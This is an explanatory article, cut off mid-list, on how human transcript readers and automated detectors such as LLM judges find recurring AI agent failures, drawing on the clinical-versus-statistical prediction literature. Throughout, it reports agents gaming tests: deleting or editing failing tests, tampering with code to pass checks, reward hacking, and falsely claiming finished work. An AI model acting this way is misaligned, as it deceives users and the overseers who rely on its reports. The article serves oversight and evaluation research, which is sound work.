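# Human overseers and automated detectors: who spots recurring AI agent failures first

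## What does it mean to notice a failure pattern?

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It consists of a large language model, the kind of AI used in chatbots, and a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results to it. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. Every run leaves a *transcript*, which contains the instructions, each action, each result and, where the developer makes it visible, the model's reasoning.

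A *failure pattern* is a mistake that AI agents repeat in run after run for the same reason. Sometimes a person spots the pattern first, and sometimes software does. Researchers have only recently begun to study when each happens, though psychologists have compared human judgment with fixed formulas for about seventy years.

Overseers can rarely read every transcript. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran agents based on nine models on 71 hacking exercises, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

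### An example

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how an online shop calculates discounts. The shop's code comes with automated tests, small programs that check whether the code still gives the right answers. The agent changes the discount code and runs the tests, and one fails. It tries again, and the same test fails. It then deletes that test and runs the remaining ones, which all pass. It reports that the bug is gone and all tests pass.

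Evaluators have seen similar behavior. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched through runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made of real bugs from open-source software. In late 2025 it published cases of agents editing the test files to skip failing tests or change the expected outputs. Those edits didn't affect the scores, because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. OpenAI's o4-mini model succeeded by tampering with the code itself, passing 5 of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have worked as real fixes, for instance by disabling the check that was failing. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a variant from software installation, in which the agent reported success and the tests passed, but only because the agent had made its own replacement for a missing component.

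It is less clear how often agents do exactly what the discount agent did. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, found no case in 504 steps of work where an agent had added a marker to skip a test. It confirmed 13 cases where an agent claimed to have finished work that hidden tests showed to be unfinished. The discount agent's false report is therefore probably a more common failure than its skipped test.

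### Judging, recognising and measuring

People use "noticing a failure" to mean three different tasks: judging whether a single run failed and at what point, recognising that several failures share a cause, and measuring how common the pattern is. A person or program that is good at one of these is not necessarily good at the others.

Judging whether an agent has failed is often easy, but what counts as a failure can be unclear even with the whole transcript open. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, faced this problem while looking for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent that wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, wrongly assuming that they were on the machine. METR decided to count these unsuccessful attempts as cheating,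 but another evaluator could reasonably have decided otherwise.

Recognising a shared cause is harder because the same outcome can have different causes, and the same mistake can occur in very different tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a missing report. One agent may fail to deliver it because the computation was too difficult, another because it stopped before saving the file, and the two need different fixes. But an agent that leaves out a spreadsheet export after analysing data has made the same mistake as one that leaves out a differently formatted export after querying a database.

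ProbeAgent, an automated system built by Huang and colleagues, tests a proposed cause of a failure by building new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the surroundings, then running the same agent on them. If there are at least three such tasks and the error recurs in two thirds or more of them, the system labels it a behaviour of the agent. If the error never recurs, the system attributes it to the original task. The researchers collected 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of models and surrounding programs, and sorted them into 536 descriptions of shared errors. This very fine division depends partly on how similar they required the failures in a group to be, so whether a team counts one failure pattern or three is to some degree a choice.

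In the discount example, a reader who finds the deleted test has judged one run. If the same reader finds another deleted test a week later in a different project and connects the two, the reader has recognised a pattern. Two colleagues who each find one deleted test but never discuss them have judged both runs correctly without recognising the pattern. Similarly, a program may flag every bad run but give its owners only a long list, with no indication that most of the entries have the same cause.

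Measuring how often a behaviour occurs requires counting all the runs, including the uneventful ones. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which studies agents operating ordinary software, reports the share of runs that show each recurring behaviour at least once. Agents gave up on the graphical interface and switched to other tools in 38% of failed runs, but also in 19% of successful ones, so the behaviour is only a hint of trouble. Someone who had read only the failed runs would have missed that. A few striking transcripts cannot show how common a behaviour is, so *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, treats exploratory reading as preparation for statistical analysis.

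Strictly speaking, noticing a failure pattern means recognising it. This requires some judgment beforehand, and it can happen long before anyone has measured anything.

### How people find failures

An *overseer* is a person who watches agents' work. Some overseers read transcripts. They may use a *rubric*, written criteria for what counts as a given failure, or do *open reading*, writing down whatever looks wrong without a rubric. They can read only a fraction of the transcripts, so what they find depends heavily on which ones they pick. Dubois and colleagues suggest random samples as well as deliberately chosen runs, such as those that hit a time or length limit or those that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. The discount agent's run might well be in that last group, since deleting a test is quicker than fixing the code.

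Expert testers choose tasks that are likely to expose a weakness, and they know the tasks well enough to tell a clever solution from a fraudulent one. METR's staff found some cheating obvious because the model described its own strategy, but they needed familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code to recognize other cases.

Then there are users, who mostly see results and complain when the results are bad. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, show how much complaints can contain. They gathered 20,574 real coding sessions and looked for places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. This gave 16,118 episodes. Two researchers read 100 of them without fixed categories and drew up a first list of types, which grew over further rounds into seven recurring forms of failure. In about 23% of the episodes the agent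 had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. (That is a share of the episodes in which something visibly went wrong. The share of all sessions is a different number.)

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that complaints miss failures when a developer repairs the agent's code without mentioning it in the conversation. Complaints are even less likely to reveal a deleted test, because the programmer sees a positive report and passing tests, and may have no reason to object until customers start getting the wrong discount.

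### How software finds failures

A *detector* is any automated method that flags runs or patterns. The simplest detectors might count how many transcripts contain an error message or flag unusually high scores, and running them on every transcript takes very little compute. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, uses tests that the agent cannot see to catch code written only to pass the visible ones.

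But simple alarms can flag too much or too little. An alarm on any change to a test file might catch the discount agent, but it would also flag legitimate edits. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents edited test files in 445 of the 504 steps because the task asked them to write new tests. Word searches can miss cases. Dubois and colleagues looked for agents that refused to do a task by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", and missed refusals that used other words.

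An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads transcripts and labels them, usually with a rubric. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a judge that receives the transcript, the intended solution to the task, and a rubric listing the known ways of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and what to leave out. Three models read each transcript and give every suspicion a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported only cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked the instances of successful cheating. The judge mostly looks for kinds of cheating that its designers already know about, but the rubric also has an "other" category for cheating that fits none of the descriptions.

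Clustering does not need the rubric. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report from a security company, describes a system that turns each step of each run into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and then groups the steps whose numbers are close. A language model names each group after looking at a small sample from it. Dar's targets include behaviour that never raises an error, such as the same pointless step in thousands of separate runs. *Gym-Anything* has a similar aim but uses more computation. A language model describes every run in its own words, without being told whether the run succeeded, and a model then searches shuffled batches of these descriptions for recurring behaviours, of which it found fifteen.

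Grouping steps by similar text is not the same as grouping them by cause, and Dar concedes that long texts are hard to cluster well. A group labelled "edits test files" would contain the discount agent's deletion alongside many legitimate edits. A person or another program still has to examine the group and recognize that a few of the edits are instances of the same failure. Once a team understands a failure, Dar's system lets it write a permanent check for that failure, which the software can then run. Evaluators can do much of this work with open-source tools, including Inspect Scout, which AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces, and the newer Transect, also from AISI.

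The roles of overseers and detectors therefore overlap. People write the rubrics, and Tang and colleagues used a language model to find the complaints in their 20,574 sessions. When a detector catches a pattern that a tester had already described, the tester noticed it first.

### How to score a reader or a detector

Four of the measures in this field are easy to mix up because each is a share of something different. A *sound* run is one without the failure in question.

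| Measure | Out of all | The share that |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | runs | contain the failure |
| Sensitivity | runs with the failure | the reader or detector flags |
| False-positive rate | sound runs | the reader or detector flags by mistake |
| Precision | flagged runs | really contain the failure |

Base rates vary widely with the setting. METR found that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of tasks and in every run of one task from another collection. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases of an agent overselling its success or weakening the checks on its work.

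Sensitivity is hard to measure because it depends on failures that nobody flagged. Dubois and colleagues advise checking a sample of the runs that a detector did not flag, a step that is tempting to skip. METR ran two methods, an alarm on high scores and an LLM judge, on the same set of runs. Both methods caught the same two cases of cheating, the judge alone caught two more, and the alarm alone caught one. Both may have missed other cases.

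Precision is easier to measure, since one only has to check the flags. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* began with 15 suspected false claims of completion and upheld 13 on review. Precision can't be calculated from the false-positive rate alone, because that rate is the share of sound runs that are flagged, while precision is the share of flags that are correct.

The remaining measure is *time to detection*, the time between a pattern's first occurrence and its recognition as a pattern. Recognition requires a person or a detector to connect the cases, so a first flag doesn't count, nor does a reader noticing a deleted test and moving on. People usually learn when the pattern first occurred only later, by going back through old transcripts.

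### The running example

Suppose the company behind the discount agent handles 10,000 runs a day. In 0.5% of them, the agent deletes a failing test and reports success. A team reads 100 randomly chosen runs a day. A detector scans every run, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

These figures are invented for illustration, though the base rate, at least, is plausible. It is a little below what METR found for o3 on its large collection of tasks. The detector's figures assume that somebody has already described this failure, so that the detector has something to look for. That may not be true when the agent first deletes a test.

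## What did studies of clinical and statistical judgment find?

Deciding whether a prisoner will break parole and deciding whether an agent's run has failed both require a single verdict from mixed evidence. In *clinical judgment*, a person combines the evidence in their head, while *statistical judgment*, also called mechanical or actuarial, uses a fixed rule or formula, so the same evidence always gives the same verdict.

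Researchers have compared clinical and statistical judgment since at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a simple method of predicting parole outcomes by counting how many of 21 factors were in a prisoner's favour. Psychiatrists did slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided, whereas the tally produced a prediction for every prisoner.

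### From Meehl's book to the meta-analyses

In the 1940s many psychologists doubted that they could learn anything about one patient from statistics about a group. Gordon Allport, a leading personality psychologist, argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that any one of them has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport thought that each delinquent either will or won't reoffend, and that only knowledge of his own life can show which.

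Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, quoted Allport's argument in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and then looked at which method had been right more often. He found about 20 studies in which clinicians and a formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as academic success or reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they did at least as well in every study, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

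Many clinicians were hostile to Meehl's book. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021) recounts their reaction for forensic scientists, who are having a similar argument about fingerprints. But studies kept producing similar results. Thirty years after the book, Meehl could point to some 90 studies, of which barely half a dozen favoured the clinician even weakly.

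William Grove and colleagues (2000) published the standard meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. It covers 136 studies on subjects that include medical diagnosis, parole, academic success and hiring. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. About half the studies found no substantial difference. Formulas kept their advantage even when the clinicians were more experienced. In a later preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the clinicians' share of wins at no more than 5%, slightly below the meta-analysis's lowest figure of 6%.

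Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies, spanning 56 years, of predictions by mental health practitioners. In the most rigorous studies, statistical methods increased accuracy by 13%. The advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the kind of formula and how much information was available. So formulas usually match clinicians or do modestly better, and clinicians seldom do clearly better.

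### Newer evidence from medicine

The evidence from medical diagnosis looks less one-sided. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) gathered 31 studies in which doctors and a statistical rule had assessed the same patients for conditions such as blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. For each of the 46 comparisons in these studies, they looked at how many patients each method cleared and what share of those patients were actually ill.

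Doctors and rules missed a similar share of ill patients in 36 of the 46 comparisons. In nine of those 36, the rules also cleared more people, which would have spared them unnecessary tests. The rules missed a larger share than the doctors in eight comparisons and a smaller share in two, but in those two they also raised more false alarms.

Much of the difference seems to come from caution. In one study of 8,138 emergency patients, doctors identified 71% of those who had a clot in the lung. A rule that cleared patients only if they had none of its warning signs identified 96%. But the rule cleared 24% of all patients, while the doctors cleared 67%. Which is better depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan.

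The doctors may have done about as well as the rules, when the psychologists often hadn't, because recording their findings in a structured way helped them. They had done this before giving a verdict in 33 of the 46 comparisons, sometimes including the very items in the rule. The studies are also poor, with 27 of the 31 at high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. However, Sanders and colleagues think one common weakness would have favoured the rules, because researchers may have known the true diagnosis when they applied them.

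There is a similar hint in child protection. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* (Zhu, Pan and Zhao, 2025) pooled 28 studies of tools for predicting harm to children. Purely actuarial tools scored 0.662, which means that such a tool would rate a child who came to harm as higher risk than one who did not about 66% of the time. Checklists based on expert consensus scored 0.580. The best results came from *structured clinical judgment*, in which a professional works through written guidelines but makes the final decision. I would not rely heavily on this ranking, because it mostly compares tools across separate studies, and a 2017 meta-analysis ranked actuarial tools first.

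### Why formulas tend to win

A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested how much that consistency helps. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each used 11 personality test scores per patient to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that weighted the 11 scores to reproduce that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the true diagnoses. Each formula imitated its psychologist but applied the same weights to every patient.

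For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the imitation predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist did, but the gains were small. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the imitations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a formula that imitates a reader can outperform the reader. The reader scores eight runs of the discount agent for suspicion, from 0 to 10, and calls a run a failure if it scores 4 or more. The formula uses two cues: whether the agent deleted a test, and whether it finished in unusually few steps.

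| Run | Deleted a test | Unusually few steps | Reader's score | Formula's score | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 0 | 1 | sound |
| 2 | no | no | 2 | 1 | sound |
| 3 | no | yes | 1 | 3 | sound |
| 4 | no | yes | 5 | 3 | sound |
| 5 | yes | no | 3 | 5 | failure |
| 6 | yes | no | 7 | 5 | failure |
| 7 | yes | yes | 6 | 7 | failure |
| 8 | yes | yes | 8 | 7 | failure |

The reader gave runs with a deleted test an average of 6 and the others an average of 2, so the formula adds 4 points for a deleted test. By the same reasoning, it adds 2 points for unusually few steps, and it starts from 1. The reader was harsh on run 4 and lenient on run 5, perhaps from tiredness, and got both wrong. The formula gets all eight runs right, although it was built only from the reader's own scores.

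But the reader may have had good reasons for those two scores. Suppose the reader noticed that in run 4 the agent had written the expected discounts directly into the code, and that the test it deleted in run 5 was an accidental duplicate. Then run 4 is a failure and run 5 is sound, so the reader gets all eight right and the formula gets only six.

Goldberg separated these two effects with an equation:

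accuracy of the psychologist = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the test scores, and G is the correlation between that sum and the imitation's predictions. Rₛ is the correlation between the imitation's predictions and the psychologist's actual ratings. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the psychologist's departures from the imitation tend to be right. The accuracy of the imitation is G × Rₑ.

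On average, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The imitation's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. For the psychologist, the first half of the equation multiplies this by 0.77, giving 0.24, and the second half adds about 0.05, for a total of about 0.29. The psychologists saw something that the weighted sum missed, but they lost slightly more accuracy by departing from it in ways unrelated to the diagnosis.

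Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes much of the inconsistency. The averaged ratings scored 0.35, better than the typical imitation, and imitating them did not raise the score further.

Inconsistency was only part of the problem. A formula fitted to the true diagnoses scored 0.46, which was 0.18 higher than the clinicians, while the imitations scored only 0.03 higher than them. Most of the remaining difference arose because the clinicians weighted the evidence poorly.

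Good weights are easy to find. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes put the cues on a common scale, gave each the correct sign, and added them with equal weights. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome in four of the comparisons Dawes reports. The last column is for a formula fitted to some cases and tested on others.

| Prediction | People | Imitations of them | Equal weights | Fitted formula |
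|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the people and their imitations every time. Dawes and a colleague also tried random weights, fixing only the direction of each cue, and these did about as well as the imitations or better. This makes it doubtful that the imitations succeeded by capturing the experts' knowledge of how to weight the cues. Knowing which cues matter, and in which direction, was enough to match the imitations. Fitted weights can do better than equal ones, but Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 cases per cue to do so reliably.

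People could learn better weights from experience, but they often don't find out how their cases ended. Goldberg describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only occasionally hears what happened to a caller. The feedback people do get can be misleading. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, serves it badly, and then gets a small tip that seems to confirm the prediction. A fitted formula has an advantage because someone had to collect the outcomes to build it.

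### The case for people

Meehl gave the best-known exception. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Someone who knows this should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can see that he is unlikely to go.

Meehl did not think the broken-leg example justified relying on clinical judgment in general. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question, whereas the special circumstances clinicians cite for overruling a formula are usually less certain and less decisive. (Whether people improve on a formula when they can override it is a separate question, about joint decisions.) Still, the example helps explain why some people resist formulas. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though nobody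 had found a clinician who did better overall.

Some experts also have intuitions that deserve trust. Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had long studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders. They set out to argue but mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess, unlike stock picking, meets both conditions.

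One of their examples shows that people can pick up useful cues before anyone has written them down. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and drew up a list of cues. Some of the cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Other nurses now learn these cues in training. We can't tell from the interviews how often the nurses raised false alarms, so the example is not evidence that they would have beaten a formula.

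Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he continued to feel certain of his judgments.

### Gathering evidence and combining it

Jack Sawyer (1966) pointed out that the debate had mixed up how evidence is gathered with how it is combined. Evidence can come from a clinician's interview with a patient or from a standard test, and in both cases either a person or a formula can combine it. Sawyer's review favoured mechanical combination however the evidence was gathered, and found clinicians' observations useful as part of that evidence.

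*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) makes the same distinction. Statistical judgment is a way of combining data, and the data can include a clinician's impressions, as they did for some formulas in Meehl's original collection.

A study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes describes, separates skill at observing relevant features from skill at combining them. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

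### How much of this applies to AI agents?

These studies are mostly about judging single cases. In the psychosis example, the diagnosis to look for and the 11 test scores to use were already chosen, and the only question was whether clinicians or formulas combined the scores better. The closest equivalent for AI agents is deciding whether one run contains a failure that somebody has already described. For that task, the findings are a good reason to prefer fixed rules when the evidence is a handful of clear cues. They also suggest starting with a simple count of warning signs when there are too few confirmed failures to fit weights.

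The research also has some bearing on measurement, because if a reader gradually becomes stricter, the rate of deleted tests will appear to rise even though the agent hasn't changed. A fixed rule may count wrongly, but it will count the same transcript the same way every time.

This research has very little bearing on recognising a new pattern. Goldberg recommended that people act as scientists, discovering new cues and building better procedures, while formulas make the predictions, but added that people's success in this role would have to be tested. The studies in the meta-analyses could not test it because they could only include failures for which a formula existed, which someone had therefore already noticed. They also measured accuracy, not speed, so they don't show whether a person or a formula would have noticed a failure first.

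Even for judging single runs, there are three reasons to apply these findings carefully. First, much of the work is finding the relevant step in a long transcript. Sawyer called this kind of work gathering, and it is where formulas have the weakest record. Second, the correct answer is often less clear. A parolee is either back in prison or not, and hidden tests can sometimes settle whether code works, but whether an agent cheated may depend on another person's reading of the same transcript. Third, developers keep replacing the models inside agents. A new model may fail in ways that leave different traces, and both a fitted formula and an experienced reader would then rely on outdated cues, though the reader may notice that something looks unfamiliar.

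### Is an LLM judge a formula?

Detectors such as word counts and hidden tests can be treated as statistical judgment and human overseers as clinical judgment, which suggests that the detectors should perform better. This comparison doesn't work well for an LLM judge.

An LLM judge is software and doesn't tire, however many transcripts it reads, but in Meehl's sense its method is closer to the clinician's. It reads prose, decides what matters and reaches an overall verdict, using weights that nobody wrote down or fitted to confirmed cases of this particular failure. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same transcript may get a different label on a second reading. Developers can switch off most of this randomness, but rewording the rubric without changing its meaning may still change the verdict.

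An LLM judge with a rubric most resembles the structured clinical judgment that Zhu and colleagues studied, because it follows written guidelines but keeps some discretion. That discretion might let it catch a broken leg that a count of deleted tests would miss, such as expected discounts written directly into the code. It also means that the 136 studies in Grove's meta-analysis are not evidence that an LLM judge will beat a human reader.

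They are better evidence for putting a fixed rule on top of such judges. CAISI averages the suspicion scores of three models and applies a cut-off, which combines clinical opinions mechanically, much like pooling the judgments of Goldberg's psychologists. Pooling cancels out errors that the judges make independently, but not misconceptions they share, and models trained on similar text may well share some. Another option, following Einhorn's study, is to have the LLM judge answer narrow questions, such as whether a test disappeared and whether the final report mentioned it, and then combine the answers with a formula.

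Giving a particular judge the same transcripts twice, and then again with a reworded rubric, directly measures how inconsistent it is. The same test works on human readers.

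## How accurately do people and AI judges read agent transcripts?

Measuring a reader's accuracy, not just consistency, requires correct answers to compare with. Automated tests may show that a run failed, but rarely what kind of mistake caused the failure or at which step. So researchers ask people to label the transcripts, treat those labels as correct, and count how often an LLM judge gives the same labels.

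MAST, a 2025 dataset by Mert Cemri and colleagues at UC Berkeley, lists 14 ways in which teams of cooperating agents fail. Experts read more than 150 transcripts and revised the definitions until three of the experts applied the list in nearly the same way. An LLM judge that had seen a few examples matched the human labels 94% of the time, according to *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, a blog post about the work.

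Who&When tests whether a judge can find where a run went wrong. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*). Three experts marked the *decisive error* in each run, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The best AI method named the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs, but the best score for naming the step was 14.2%.

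### Cohen's kappa

A high percentage can be misleading when most runs get the same label. Only 0.5% of the discount agent's runs contain a deleted test, so a judge that never reports anything would be right 99.5% of the time. Many studies therefore report *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of runs on which the readers agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same number of flags at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers commonly call a kappa of about 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial" agreement.

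In this invented example, two readers check 100 runs for deleted tests. They agree on 90 of the runs in every column.

| | Common failure | Rare failure | Rare failure, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the run | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the first reader flags it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second reader flags it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags it | 45 | 88 | 90 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% | 90.5% |
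| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 | −0.05 |

In the middle column, each reader flags 7 runs and passes 93. If they chose which runs to flag at random, they would both pass about 86.5% of the runs (0.93 × 0.93) and both flag about 0.5% (0.07 × 0.07), so they would agree on about 87%. They actually agree on 90%, which is only slightly better than chance.

Real judges can also have a low kappa when most transcripts get the same label. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a judge agreed with a human annotator on 77% of 100 transcripts, but the annotator gave 90 of them the same label and kappa was only 0.14. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which covers coding agents that overstep their limits, reports kappas for the judge Gemini-3-Flash ranging from 0.85 for file reading to slightly below zero for two rare violations. A few disagreements about rare cases are enough to lower kappa this much, so a very low kappa may mean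 that the sample had too few failures to test the judge.

Kappa also can't show which reader is right, or whether both are wrong in the same way. The MAST judge's 94% corresponds to a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.88 among the three experts.

### Whether a run failed, and how

People agree fairly well on whether a run failed. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two annotators read 2,518 transcripts of agents doing programming, computer and science tasks. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake. Three people who labelled 100 transcripts for *MM-ToolSandBox* reached 0.78. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of phone-agent runs. About half of those runs succeeded, so this also corresponds to a kappa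 of roughly 0.77.

LLM judges can come close to this. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, a judge that read whole transcripts had a kappa of at least 0.64 with each of four annotators. A version that graded the steps separately was more lenient, wrongly passing 188 of the criteria that people had failed, compared with 79 for the whole-transcript judge. Longer runs seem harder to judge. Rahman and colleagues tried six leading models as judges on runs of up to 200 steps, and each model either flagged too many sound runs or missed too many failed ones.

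Agreement on the type of failure depends much more on the definitions. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted 1,196 failures that developers had reported on GitHub, and 397 from research papers, into 65 types. Each was a short account of a single failure, so nobody had to search a long transcript. Even so, agreement in a pilot was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between types were unclear. After the team rewrote the definitions, a second person independently labeled a sample and matched the original labels with a kappa of 0.65 for the GitHub failures and 0.72 for those from papers. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 labeled the full set and scored 0.81 and 0.72.

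The model and the second person worked on different numbers of cases, and the second person saw neither the earlier labels nor the model's output, so the results do not show that the model reads better. The main annotator could also use labels suggested by language models, so some of the agreement between the annotator and DeepSeek may come from those suggestions. Li and colleagues report human–human and human–model agreement separately and treat the latter only as supporting evidence.

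LLM judges classify mistakes more reliably into broad categories than narrow ones. When Rahman and colleagues asked two LLM judges to classify mistakes that people had already located, the judges' kappa was 0.66 for ten broad families but 0.30 for the 88 categories within them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that classified whole debates between agents. This matters because failure patterns are usually narrow, and a developer can't tell what to fix from a label like "poor planning," which covers too many causes.

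A narrow label may still work well if it describes something visible. Two judges in *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) agreed closely on labels about how information flowed between robots. They agreed on "wrong reasoning" in 80% of runs, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.17. Deleting a test is a visible action, so a label for it is much closer to the information-flow labels than to "wrong reasoning".

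### Finding the step

Newer models have improved only modestly on Who&When. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the dataset creators' best scores for identifying the step that caused the failure were 25.5% on the part with teams assembled by an algorithm and 8.8% on the part with a team that engineers designed by hand. On the algorithm-assembled part, *AgenTracer* (2025) reports 31.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 29.5% for GPT-4.1, even though both models were given the correct answer to the task.

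In *DeFA* (2026), judges that checked one step at a time found the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs and came within three steps in about 60%. Three steps is a wide margin, because a typical run by an algorithm-assembled team has only about ten steps.

Rahman and colleagues collected longer runs. They asked readers to find the *first mistake*, the earliest step that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and that led away from a solution. The best AI judge found it in 26.8% of programming runs, and the best score on computer tasks was 32.3%. The two human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.73, so they must have picked the same step in most runs.

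Some of this gap may reflect training more than reading ability. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the human labels, and it located mistakes better than the much larger judges. Models may also detect errors that they don't identify when asked. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a simple classifier that used the internal activations of a small Qwen model to find the failing step in 47.6% of Who&When test runs. The Qwen model itself found the step in 14.3% of runs when asked directly.

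But a method can sometimes find the labelled step without working out what went wrong in the run. If annotators tend to mark early steps, guessing an early step will score well. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested predictors that used only such clues, such as a step's position or wording, and they matched or beat GPT-4.1 on every benchmark it examined. Rahman and colleagues checked for this, and the first mistakes in their data are spread too widely for guessing a fixed position to work. Their data can't show whether the annotators marked the steps that actually caused the failures.

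### Re-running the agent

Anyone who marks a decisive error is guessing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* by restarting the agent from different points of its own failed run and counting how often it still succeeded.

1. They gave a coding agent, built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and let it try each task eight times. They took failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times. On the other tasks it nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, so a failed run would reveal little about where things went wrong.
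2. They repeated the recorded commands of each run in a fresh copy of its software environment, checking that the outputs and changed files matched the originals. About a quarter of the transcripts didn't match, for example because a program had printed random values, and the researchers dropped them. This left 47 failed runs.
3. They restarted the agent eight times from each of a series of saved points, every 5 steps at first and every 10 later on. The agent saw exactly the history it had seen before and could use whatever remained of its 100-step limit. The task's own tests decided whether each attempt succeeded.
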